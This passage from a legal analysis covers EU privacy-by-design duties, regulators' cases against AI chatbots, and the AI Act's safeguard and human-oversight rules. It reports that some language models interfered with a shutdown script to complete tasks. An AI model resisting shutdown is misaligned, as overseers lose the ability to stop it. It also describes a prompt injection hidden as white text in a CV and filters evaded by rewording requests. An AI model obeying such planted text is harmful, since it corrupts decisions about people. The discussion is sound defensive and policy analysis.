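More recent studies find better support for developers but much the same uncertainty about who is responsible for privacy. *The Perspective of Agile Software Developers on Data Privacy* found more formal training in software teams than earlier studies had, although developers still confused privacy with security. Some companies now employ specialist privacy engineers. Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 of them in the United States and found that their responsibilities varied widely between employers.

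Having specialists can make it easier for everyone else to leave privacy to them. Interface designers interviewed for *Privacy Starts with UI* (2026) described deferring to legal, compliance or development teams. Lawyers decided what a consent screen said and when it appeared, engineers decided what was feasible, and the designers had little room to improve the screen. Things went better when designers learned the privacy requirements early and had regular contact with the lawyers. *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law* (2026), based on interviews with 12 people who argue for privacy at work, describes the resistance that even committed designers meet.

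Developers who want to follow the law may struggle to find out what it requires. In *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (2025), researchers gave 30 developers a description of an app containing likely GDPR problems they had planted, such as sharing users' location. Possible solutions included an impact assessment and a contract with the hosting company, but also encrypting the data, anonymising it or collecting less of it. The title is one participant's comment on the task.

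The most direct evidence on the law's influence is discouraging. *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (2024) compared software teams in different regions and found no regional differences in the use of privacy-enhancing technologies, the use of privacy impact assessments or whether the company had a chief privacy officer. It concluded that company culture mattered and regional regulation did not. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe, and many other countries have copied parts of it. A team in Brazil or California may therefore be following rules much like Europe's, which would hide the law's effect.

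### Which safeguards have spread

Private accounts for children are the clearest case of a default that has spread. Controls for customers are also common. Some of the school products the ICO audited let schools decide which information to share, how long to keep it and which functions to turn on. Several companies had switched off non-essential uses of data by default, and the auditors cited strong access controls as an example of good practice. One company tested its software on invented pupils instead of real ones.

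Companies have made less progress on deletion. In June 2020 Google set new accounts to delete web and app activity after 18 months, four months after Ireland opened its inquiry into location data. People with existing accounts had to turn on automatic deletion themselves. Among the school software companies, about 70% either had no clear limit on how long they kept children's data or could not justify the limit they had. Some promised to delete information but kept an anonymised copy for their own use, and one could still link its copy to an identifiable person. A few products made it difficult to erase anything.

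Collecting less data is the safeguard that has spread least. Trackers remained in most apps, and many school products asked for information they did not need. Rubinstein and Good wanted Article 25 to require this kind of protection, but it is also the kind that companies lose the most by adopting. Customers can see a private account or a settings page, and the company still keeps nearly all of its data. When a developer leaves out a field, customers don't see the omission, and the company may lose data it could have used for advertising or product development. Ro's 2026 guide for privacy professionals, *Focus areas when implementing data protection by design and by default*, still describes practice as inconsistent.

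Advertising to children is an important exception. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap have stopped using profiles to target advertisements at children, giving up a profitable use of data. They began with partial restrictions in 2021, as the Children's Code was taking effect, and finished in 2023, when the Digital Services Act's ban on this kind of advertising started to apply to the largest platforms. Under the ban, companies don't have to decide what is appropriate.

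## How has the duty fared against AI systems?

Appropriate safeguards are harder to determine for a chatbot than for a checkout form. A chatbot such as ChatGPT has a sign-up page and account settings, which engineers can change in the usual way. It also runs on a model trained on huge amounts of text, much of it about real people. So far regulators have applied Article 25 mostly to the sign-up pages and settings, and barely to the models.

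### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In March 2023, after press reports of a data breach, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from the country. On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a set of required changes.

Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and added an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The age check was weak because it relied on users to give their real date of birth. But the ban changed a product with millions of users in about a month, much faster than the fines described earlier.

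The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It had found that OpenAI:

- failed to notify it of the data breach
- could not prove that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started
- gave people inadequate information about the use of their data
- had no system for verifying users' ages
- did not carry out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

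The Garante originally found a breach of Article 25, but only over the missing age checks. It dealt with training under the rules on legal basis and accountability. Even if the fine had stood, developers would have learned little from it about how Article 25 applies to a model.

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not examine the others, including the one to the Article 25 finding. The annulment is therefore no evidence that Article 25 is too vague for AI, or that OpenAI's age checks were good enough.

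### How OpenAI's regulator changed during the case

Each data protection authority normally enforces the GDPR in its own country. But under the one-stop-shop rule, if a company works across borders and has an establishment in the EU, the authority in the country of its main or only establishment takes the lead. If the bookshop had its head office in Lisbon and customers in Rome, Portugal's authority would lead. It would consult the other authorities concerned, and the EDPB would settle any dispute between them.

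Companies without an EU establishment do not benefit from the rule, so any national authority can act against them. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched. On 15 February 2024 the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment. The Garante had sent OpenAI formal charges 20 days earlier, but fined it more than eight months after the recognition.

The Garante argued that jurisdiction had moved to Ireland only for continuing breaches, and that it could still punish those completed before February 2024. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. The court also objected that the Garante's approach would require a judge to examine the merits of a case just to find out which authority could hear it.

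The distinction would not have helped much in design cases anyway. The duty under Article 25 lasts as long as the processing, so a missing safeguard is usually a continuing breach. After this judgment, a company from outside the EU can change its regulator partway through a case by establishing itself in a member state.

The rule still makes sense for design duties. Companies usually build one version of a product for the whole EU, and would struggle to comply if several authorities ordered different changes to it. But enforcement everywhere then depends heavily on one authority. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened investigations into ChatGPT. By March 2026 none had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, although a representative of one authority had said that its decision was ready. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that OpenAI's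 move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen several of these cases. If so, those cases stalled because of how the EU divides up enforcement, regardless of how well Article 25 is worded.

National authorities can still handle a case that affects only their own country or that the lead authority declines. They can also take urgent measures for up to three months, so an authority could probably still impose a short ban like Italy's. It would be harder to use that power to supervise a year-long redesign.

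### What Ireland has obtained by negotiation

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, has often dealt with AI by negotiating. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed training in May 2025 with clearer notices and an easier way to object. It also removed identifying details from the data and filtered the model's output. The last two are architectural safeguards, and the regulator obtained them without a formal finding under Article 25.

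X, the social media platform, was less cooperative. In August 2024 the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train its Grok chatbot, and X agreed to suspend the processing permanently. Training became an issue again in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing a POLITICO report, X had trained models on information about other people collected by its AI agent, Grok Bot, and suspended this after the regulator intervened.

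Negotiations of this kind are becoming more common. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) reported that its AI-related work with companies had increased significantly between 2021 and 2025. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, describes recent talks with several global technology companies about agents and model training.

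Private discussions between a regulator and a company can protect people much sooner than a six-year inquiry. But other developers cannot rely on them as they could on a published decision, because they do not know which safeguards the regulator considered necessary and which the company simply offered. This is likely to be hardest for small companies, which rarely have such discussions.

### The inquiry into Grok's images

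In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress that person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 images sexualising children appeared on the platform.

The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into X on 17 February 2026 that expressly covers Article 25, along with the GDPR's basic principles, the legal basis for using the data and the duty to carry out an impact assessment. The regulator does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. That would not be unusual, since its Instagram inquiry took two years.

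The inquiry could answer a question the ChatGPT case did not reach, because the suspected fault lies in what the system produced. The regulator will have to consider whether X should have built in a refusal or an image filter before launch. The wording of Article 25 should not be much of an obstacle, because almost nobody would call it appropriate for a public chatbot to make sexualised images of children on request. X also did not need to predict an unusual reaction or assess a new technology to see the risk.

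The Court of Justice's Russmedia ruling on marketplace advertisements should also help the regulator. X's own system made the images and X published them, so it seems harder for X than for Russmedia to argue that it was merely hosting other people's content.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has. Her article is about the Digital Services Act, under which the European Commission is also investigating X, but the question applies equally to the GDPR. The EU's new ban on nudification systems will make future cases easier to prove, but it leaves open why a duty that already applied to X did not prevent this one.

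### Age checks for chatbot companions

Italy has been able to go further against companies without an EU establishment. Replika, a chatbot made by the San Francisco company Luka, acts as a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. It was meant for adults, but in February 2023 it asked new users only for their name, email address and gender. It did not block users who said they were children, and some of its answers were sexually explicit. The Garante ordered Luka to stop using the data of people in Italy.

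In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order on conditions. Luka had to ask for users' ages when they registered and add a "cooling-off period", so that a child who had been refused could not immediately enter a different date of birth. It also had to plan a way to keep out under-18s, possibly by analysing users' language. Luka reported in July that it had met the conditions.

When the Garante tested the system for its final decision, it found three gaps, described in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025):

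- A child could register with a false date of birth and later enter the real one in the profile without losing access.
- The 24-hour cooling-off period did not work if the child used a private browsing window and another email address.
- The chatbot asked users to confirm their age only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18.

The Garante found a breach of the design paragraph and gave Luka 30 days to close the gaps. It left Luka to decide how to do so, but an engineer could turn each of these findings into a test. The Garante also fined Luka €5 million, according to its *AI* press release, and Luka has challenged the decision in court.

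The Garante did not accept that the lack of an agreed European standard for age checks excused Luka. TikTok had avoided a finding of breach over its age checks because the state of the art was uncertain, but TikTok had some checks in place, whereas Replika had none in February 2023. A regulator needs to know much less about the state of the art to find a breach when a safeguard is missing than when one exists but may be inadequate.

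Luka also tried to use the one-stop-shop rule, claiming to have an establishment in the Netherlands. But it never named the Dutch company or produced any documents, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco, so the Garante kept the case.

In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies €158,000. The American company runs Character.AI, where users, including minors, chat with AI characters. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Character Technologies EUR 158'000 and ordered compliance measures* (2026) lists Article 25's paragraph on data protection by default among the provisions breached. The company must improve its age checks, make sure its cooling-off period works and set minors' accounts to private by default, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei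 dati*. Instagram and TikTok had the same fault in their default settings, so the Garante could apply an established rule to a new kind of product.

Article 25 can also apply to the architecture of an AI system. In May 2024 the EDPB considered airports that use facial recognition to speed up boarding, and concluded that passengers should keep their own biometric data or at least hold the only key to it. The EDPB could derive this fairly precise design from the GDPR's open wording because these systems keep each passenger's data as a separate record. The Garante (2026) reports that Italy suspended such a system at Milan's Linate airport in 2025. The system stored the data of more than 24,500 passengers in a central archive without giving them enough control over it.

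### Personal data in a trained model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nobody can look up a person in the weights as they would in a database. But models memorise some of their training text, especially passages that occur many times. In 2021 researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.

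Suppose the bank from the earlier example trains its chatbot on a year of customer conversations and then deletes the conversations on time. The model might still repeat that a named customer had fallen behind on a mortgage. If the customer asked the bank to erase this, the bank would have no record to delete. Destroying an encryption key would not help either, since it would not change the model's weights.

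The bank could retrain the model without that conversation, which might be affordable for a small model but can cost many millions of euros for one of the largest. The bank could also add a filter that blocks answers containing the customer's details.

Filters can block more than the error they target. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

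Developers can add safeguards at several points, each with its own weakness:

| When | Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | Leave out sources the model does not need | Useful text often mentions people |
| Preparing the data | Remove names, contact details and repeated passages | The remaining context may still identify someone |
| Training | Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record | The model usually becomes less accurate |
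| After training | Unlearning, which adjusts the weights to remove the effect of certain data | It is hard to prove that nothing remains |
| In use | Filter the answers | The data stay in the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run it without the filter |

Article 25 requires the developer to consider the earlier safeguards before training starts. A filter can still count as a measure, but it does not excuse a developer who could easily have left the data out.

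The bank's better option is not to train on the conversations. The chatbot could look up a customer's file when needed and keep nothing afterwards. The file would stay in an ordinary database, where automatic deletion and access limits work. Article 25 could reasonably lead a bank to choose this design.

A developer of a general-purpose model can't do the same, because the model has to learn from a great deal of text before anyone knows what people will use it for. The default paragraph's test of what each purpose requires works well for a checkout form but gives little guidance when the purpose is to answer questions about almost anything. The wording is a problem here, and even faster or better-funded regulators would still have to decide what the test means.

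### What Opinion 28/2024 settles

The EDPB addressed part of this problem in December 2024 in Opinion 28/2024, which Ireland had requested during its talks with Meta. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract training data about a person from it or obtain such data by asking it questions. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

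If a model passes this test, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, which gives developers a reason to clean their data and limit memorisation. They have to document these measures and show how well the model resisted attacks. The attack results are stronger evidence than a written rationale because they reflect how the finished model behaves.

The opinion also covers models trained on data that the developer had no right to use. If the model still contains personal data, a company that buys it should check whether the developer broke the law. The bank would face the same difficulty as the bookshop with its ready-made form, but somebody else's training data is much harder to inspect than a form. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not make later use of the model unlawful.

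Regulators can order a developer to erase unlawfully used data, or even the model itself if that is proportionate. An order to delete a model would be clear but very expensive to follow. That risk should make developers more careful about their data sources, but regulators may hesitate to order the deletion of a model that thousands of other businesses depend on.

The opinion leaves Article 25 out of its analysis, although it calls data protection by design an essential safeguard. It lists possible measures, including careful selection of sources, differential privacy and output filters, but does not specify which a developer must adopt. France's regulator went a little further in its February 2025 guidance on people's rights over AI models. It accepts that retraining can be disproportionate and that a developer may then rely on filters if it can show that they work. It prefers general filters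 for personal data to a blacklist of people who have complained, because a blacklist protects only those who knew to ask.

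## What do AI rules require to be built in?

More than two years after ChatGPT came out, France's data protection regulator had to decide when developers could use a filter instead of retraining a model. EU legislators made more of these choices in advance for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act lists several things such a system must be able to do before a company may sell it.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example buys a tool that ranks job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the software company that sells the tool, as its provider, must meet the design requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the 2026 amendment delayed these requirements but left most of their wording unchanged.

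### Designing out a risk before warning about it

Article 9 requires the provider to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from misuse that it could reasonably foresee. It must deal with them in a set order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through the system's design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that it cannot eliminate.
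3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

Makers of machinery have long followed the same order, fitting a guard to a saw before printing a warning. Suppose the ranking tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. If the provider can stop the tool from using the gaps, a note in the manual asking recruiters to be careful isn't enough. Article 25 of the GDPR sets no such order, so a controller has more room to argue that a procedure would be sufficient.

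Article 9 does not mention cost, which is a factor in Article 25. But it covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or information, and providers will probably argue that cost affects what is reasonable. The remaining risk also has to be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not say who judges this or by what measure, so the provider makes the first judgement.

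The provider must test the system before selling it, using measures and thresholds that the provider itself chose before testing. The maker of the ranking tool, for example, might accept a five-point gap between the shares of men and women the tool shortlists. Discrimination law might forbid that gap, but the AI Act sets no numerical limit.

### Logs, instructions and accuracy

Article 12 requires automatic logging. The logs must help people spot when the system becomes risky and help the provider and deployer monitor it in use. An authority can also demand the logs that a provider controls, so it does not have to rely on the company's account of what the system did. The minimum storage period is six months, but some data protection inquiries have lasted six years, so an authority would need to request the logs early.

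Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, but it doesn't specify how. Most of its detail concerns the instructions for use, which must state what the system is for, how accurate it was in tests, which circumstances could make it dangerous, and how people can oversee it. The bank could learn from them that the ranking tool performs worse on foreign qualifications. The provider could supply this information without changing the tool, although Article 9 might require it to fix the weakness first.

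Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no minimum, but the provider has to declare the accuracy it achieved, so buyers can at least compare products. The article names several kinds of attack, including data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and inputs designed to make a model err, but leaves the defence to the provider.

The general wording around that list can cover attacks that the list does not name. For example, a job applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the ranking tool to put them first. This is called prompt injection, and it became a common problem only when companies started building products on language models. Article 15 doesn't mention it, but it requires systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their outputs, so the provider still has to deal with it.

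### How specific the rules are

The table compares these articles with Article 25 of the GDPR, using the four levels of specificity: outcome, function, technique and parameter.

| Provision | What it requires | Level | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 25, design | Measures that put data protection principles into effect | Outcome | Almost everything about the measures |
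| GDPR Article 25, default | Use of only the data each purpose needs, unless someone changes the settings | Close to a function | The purposes, and how to build the default |
| AI Act Article 9 | Risks reduced through design before warnings | Outcome, with an order of priority | The measures, and at first what risk is acceptable |
| AI Act Article 12 | Automatic logging | Function, with minimum contents for remote biometric identification | The format, and most of the events to log |
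| AI Act Article 13 | Output that deployers can interpret, with instructions | Outcome for the system, fixed contents for the document | How to make the output understandable |
| AI Act Article 14 | People able to monitor, override and stop the system | Function, with a parameter for remote biometric identification (two reviewers) | The controls and the screen |
| AI Act Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Outcome | The level and the method |
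| AI Act Article 55, most capable general-purpose models | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, protection against attack | Outcome, with some procedures | The tests and the safeguards |
| AI Act Article 5, nudification ban | Safeguards that reliably prevent the banned images | Outcome, narrowly defined | The safeguards |

None of these rules requires a particular technique. The AI Act is clearly more specific than Article 25 on logging and human oversight, where it requires systems to have certain functions. Elsewhere it uses words like "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "acceptable", and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail.

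Under the Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not require a log or a stop control in the model itself, but it does require them in a high-risk system built with the model.

### What changed from the GDPR model

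The AI Act places the duty on the provider, the company that can change the software. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the bookshop was responsible for a checkout form that somebody else had written.

A buyer can still become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the bank used its customer service chatbot to screen job applicants, it would take on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the terms of use could make the bank's new duties hard to meet.

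Much of what the law requires also depends on how the provider describes its product. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, points out that the same software can fall into different risk classes depending on its intended purpose, and that a careful provider can word its materials to avoid some rules or even the whole Act. Article 25 of the GDPR has a similar weakness, since the controller chooses the purposes of the processing. A provider may also conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it must document and register that conclusion. The maker of the ranking tool could not use this exception, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

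The Act's requirements also apply before sale. The provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements, then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods. For most uses on the high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body. Certain biometric systems need an outside assessor if the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the rules for that product.

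A self-assessment is weaker than an inspection, and a company can fill in the forms carefully and still misjudge its system. But it improves on Article 25 of the GDPR, which does not require a company to declare anything before launch. The provider signs specific claims, for example that the tool keeps logs and that a user can override it, and an authority can check those claims by examining the product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Commission can also require outside assessment for other high-risk uses without new legislation.

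### What human oversight means in the Act

Human oversight is the requirement that depends most on what happens after the sale. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able, as appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
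- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system when that is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Human oversight is therefore partly an organisational measure, even though the law is about product design.

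An inspector can easily check whether the ranking tool has an override button. It is harder to check whether users are aware of automation bias, because awareness is a state of mind. A provider might put a banner above the ranking that says "AI can make mistakes" and claim to have dealt with the problem. Researchers have tested whether people in this position catch the machine's errors, and the results are mostly poor.

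### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

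Explanations, the usual remedy, did not solve the problem in a larger experiment. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it also showed which parts of the X-ray it had relied on. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The biased model's explanations often highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have revealed the bias.

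Training doesn't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and question their answers. Those who received sound advice from the model scored 84.9% on average, while those who received advice with planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. The study was small, and the gap might have been wider without the training.

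*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the closest experiment to the bank's case. In it, 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. A recruiter who sees one ranking at a time may be unable to notice a bias that only shows up across hundreds of applicants. In that case, a review screen for individual decisions would not help, and the provider has to find the bias in testing.

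All of these studies used test cases rather than real patients or applicants, and the researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make. It's unclear which way this biases the results. Frequent errors could make participants suspicious, and errors in real work may be so rare that reviewers stop looking for them.

Human review can still be useful. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either. Review therefore seems to work best when the reviewer has information the system lacks, as when a recruiter has met the applicant.

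### Two reviewers and a stop button

The strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that searches a database for a face caught on camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, border control and asylum authorities where they consider two checks disproportionate.

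A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers judge independently. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms a false match a hypothetical 40% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If both are swayed by the same high similarity score, the figure could be close to 40%, and the second check would add almost nothing.

An error rate that high is plausible. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people lists of possible matches from a passport database, and participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, though specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better. "Competence" in Article 14 ought to mean the examiners' level of skill, but the text does not specify this.

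A required stop control can still be hard to use. A recruiter has time to stop a ranking tool, but an AI agent that makes payments may finish the job before anyone reaches the button. The control also has to work even if the system interferes with it. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that some leading language models interfered with a shutdown script in order to complete their tasks. A provider should therefore put the stop outside the model, for example in a control that cuts off the model's access to the payment system. Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state", which arguably requires an external stop, since a payment agent that can keep running after someone presses the button is not safe.

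Review screens can be designed to reduce over-reliance on AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested screens that made people think before accepting the AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own decision first. These screens reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Providers that want satisfied customers have a reason not to build them, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't clearly require them.

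Authorities could close part of this gap without changing the law. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and Article 9 requires testing against thresholds set in advance. A provider could plant errors in its product before launch and count how many the reviewers catch. An authority could reasonably expect to see that number, just as a data protection authority can ask a controller to show that its measure works.

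### When the duties apply

The 2026 amendment to the Act gives providers more time to prepare for most high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The European Union explained in the preamble that standards and the national arrangements for supervision and assessment were late.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions, such as social scoring |
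| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Chatbots must tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The nudification ban, and the end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | Design requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Design requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
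| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row reflects a generous rule for existing systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, unless the system is intended for public authorities. If the ranking tool goes on sale in November 2027, the provider can keep selling that version to private employers without built-in logging. The GDPR had no such exemption, so the bookshop had to correct a checkout form installed three years before the GDPR applied. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch early and postpone major redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

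The amendment also moved machinery out of the group of products that the design requirements cover directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Does the nudification ban depend on safeguards?

The nudification ban, which also covers child sexual abuse material, is the newest of these rules and already applies, unlike the high-risk design requirements. It followed worldwide anger at the sexualised images that Grok produced, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Michael McNamara, one of the two lawmakers who steered the amendment through the European Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in Parliament's *AI Act* press release. That is accurate for an app whose purpose is to undress strangers, because adding filters can't make such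 an app legal.

For general image generators, the ban depends on safeguards. Almost any good image model can produce a nude picture, and the preamble says the ban should not stop companies from developing that ability. A company breaks the law if its system lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the banned images from it without significant technical changes. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) accordingly describes the rule as a condition of entering the EU market.

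An image editor might refuse any request containing the word "naked", yet produce the same result when users ask for transparent clothes. Rewording a request is not a significant technical change, so the word filter would probably not be adequate. The provider would also have to fix the loophole once it noticed it or was told about it. If someone downloaded an openly published model and retrained it on pornography, the original provider would have a good argument that the images required a significant change.

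A company may still sell a tool that makes intimate images of consenting adults, but consent makes no difference for child sexual abuse material. Under the preamble, the company should build in a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. The Court of Justice required Russmedia's marketplace to make a similar check, but here the legislators wrote it down in advance.

"Reasonable and adequate" is as open-ended as Article 25's "appropriate", and both depend on the state of the art. But the forbidden result is much narrower. A tester can send an image generator a thousand requests and count the failures, while no comparable test shows whether a company has respected data protection principles in general. Testing for child abuse images could itself be a crime, so the preamble mentions that authorised testing can fall under a defence in national law.

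The ban on non-consensual images also leaves gaps because it covers only realistic images that show intimate parts or sexual activity. A tool that puts a real woman in a bikini without her consent would not be covered, even if she found the picture humiliating. She would have to rely on the GDPR, criminal law or her right to her own image.

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. No authority can have enforced the high-risk design requirements yet, because they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. As of 5 December 2026, the nudification ban had applied for three days, and no case under it appears to be public. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027,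 according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies have to comply before they know how the Commission interprets "adequate".

Breaching the AI Act's ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of up to €70 million, compared with €20 million for breaching Article 25 of the GDPR. For small businesses, the Act applies the lower amount instead. The maker of a nudification app with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000, so an order to take the app off the market may be a stronger deterrent.

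Enforcement against the largest companies will work differently from enforcement under the GDPR. The AI Office alone supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems that are part of a very large online platform, with some exceptions. Grok on X fits that description, so the AI Office would handle a future case instead of the Irish authorities. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

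The AI Office can also accept a company's promises and make them binding, much as Ireland's regulator has negotiated changes with Meta and X. But the AI Office must publish the main content of each such decision, so other developers will be able to see which safeguards it accepted.

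## Who turns an open-ended duty into a concrete design?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires the bank's ranking tool to keep a log, but its maker still has to decide whether to record every applicant's score, each change a recruiter makes, or the version of the model behind each ranking. The company needs an answer before it finishes the product, but the AI Office's published decisions will show what the office accepted from one company after an investigation.

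Someone has to make choices like these whenever a law is neutral, which is why Almada treats neutrality as delegation. On that view, who makes the choices and what legal limits bind them matter more than whether a statute mentions a technology. He also identifies gaps in competence and legitimacy, meaning that the people who choose may be poorly equipped to do so, or may have a weak claim to choose for everyone else.

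In Europe, a committee can write a standard, experts can write a code, a regulator can issue guidance, and the Commission can tell one company how to change one product.

### How a standard gets legal force

EU product law has worked in roughly the same way since 1985. Legislators set "essential requirements", and standards bodies supply the technical detail. For AI, the bodies are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

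1. The Commission sends a request listing the legal requirements to cover.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards by consensus. National standards bodies appoint its experts, and Commission officials attend as observers.
3. Anyone with an interest can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.
4. CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard, normally after a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks it against the Act and the request.
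6. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

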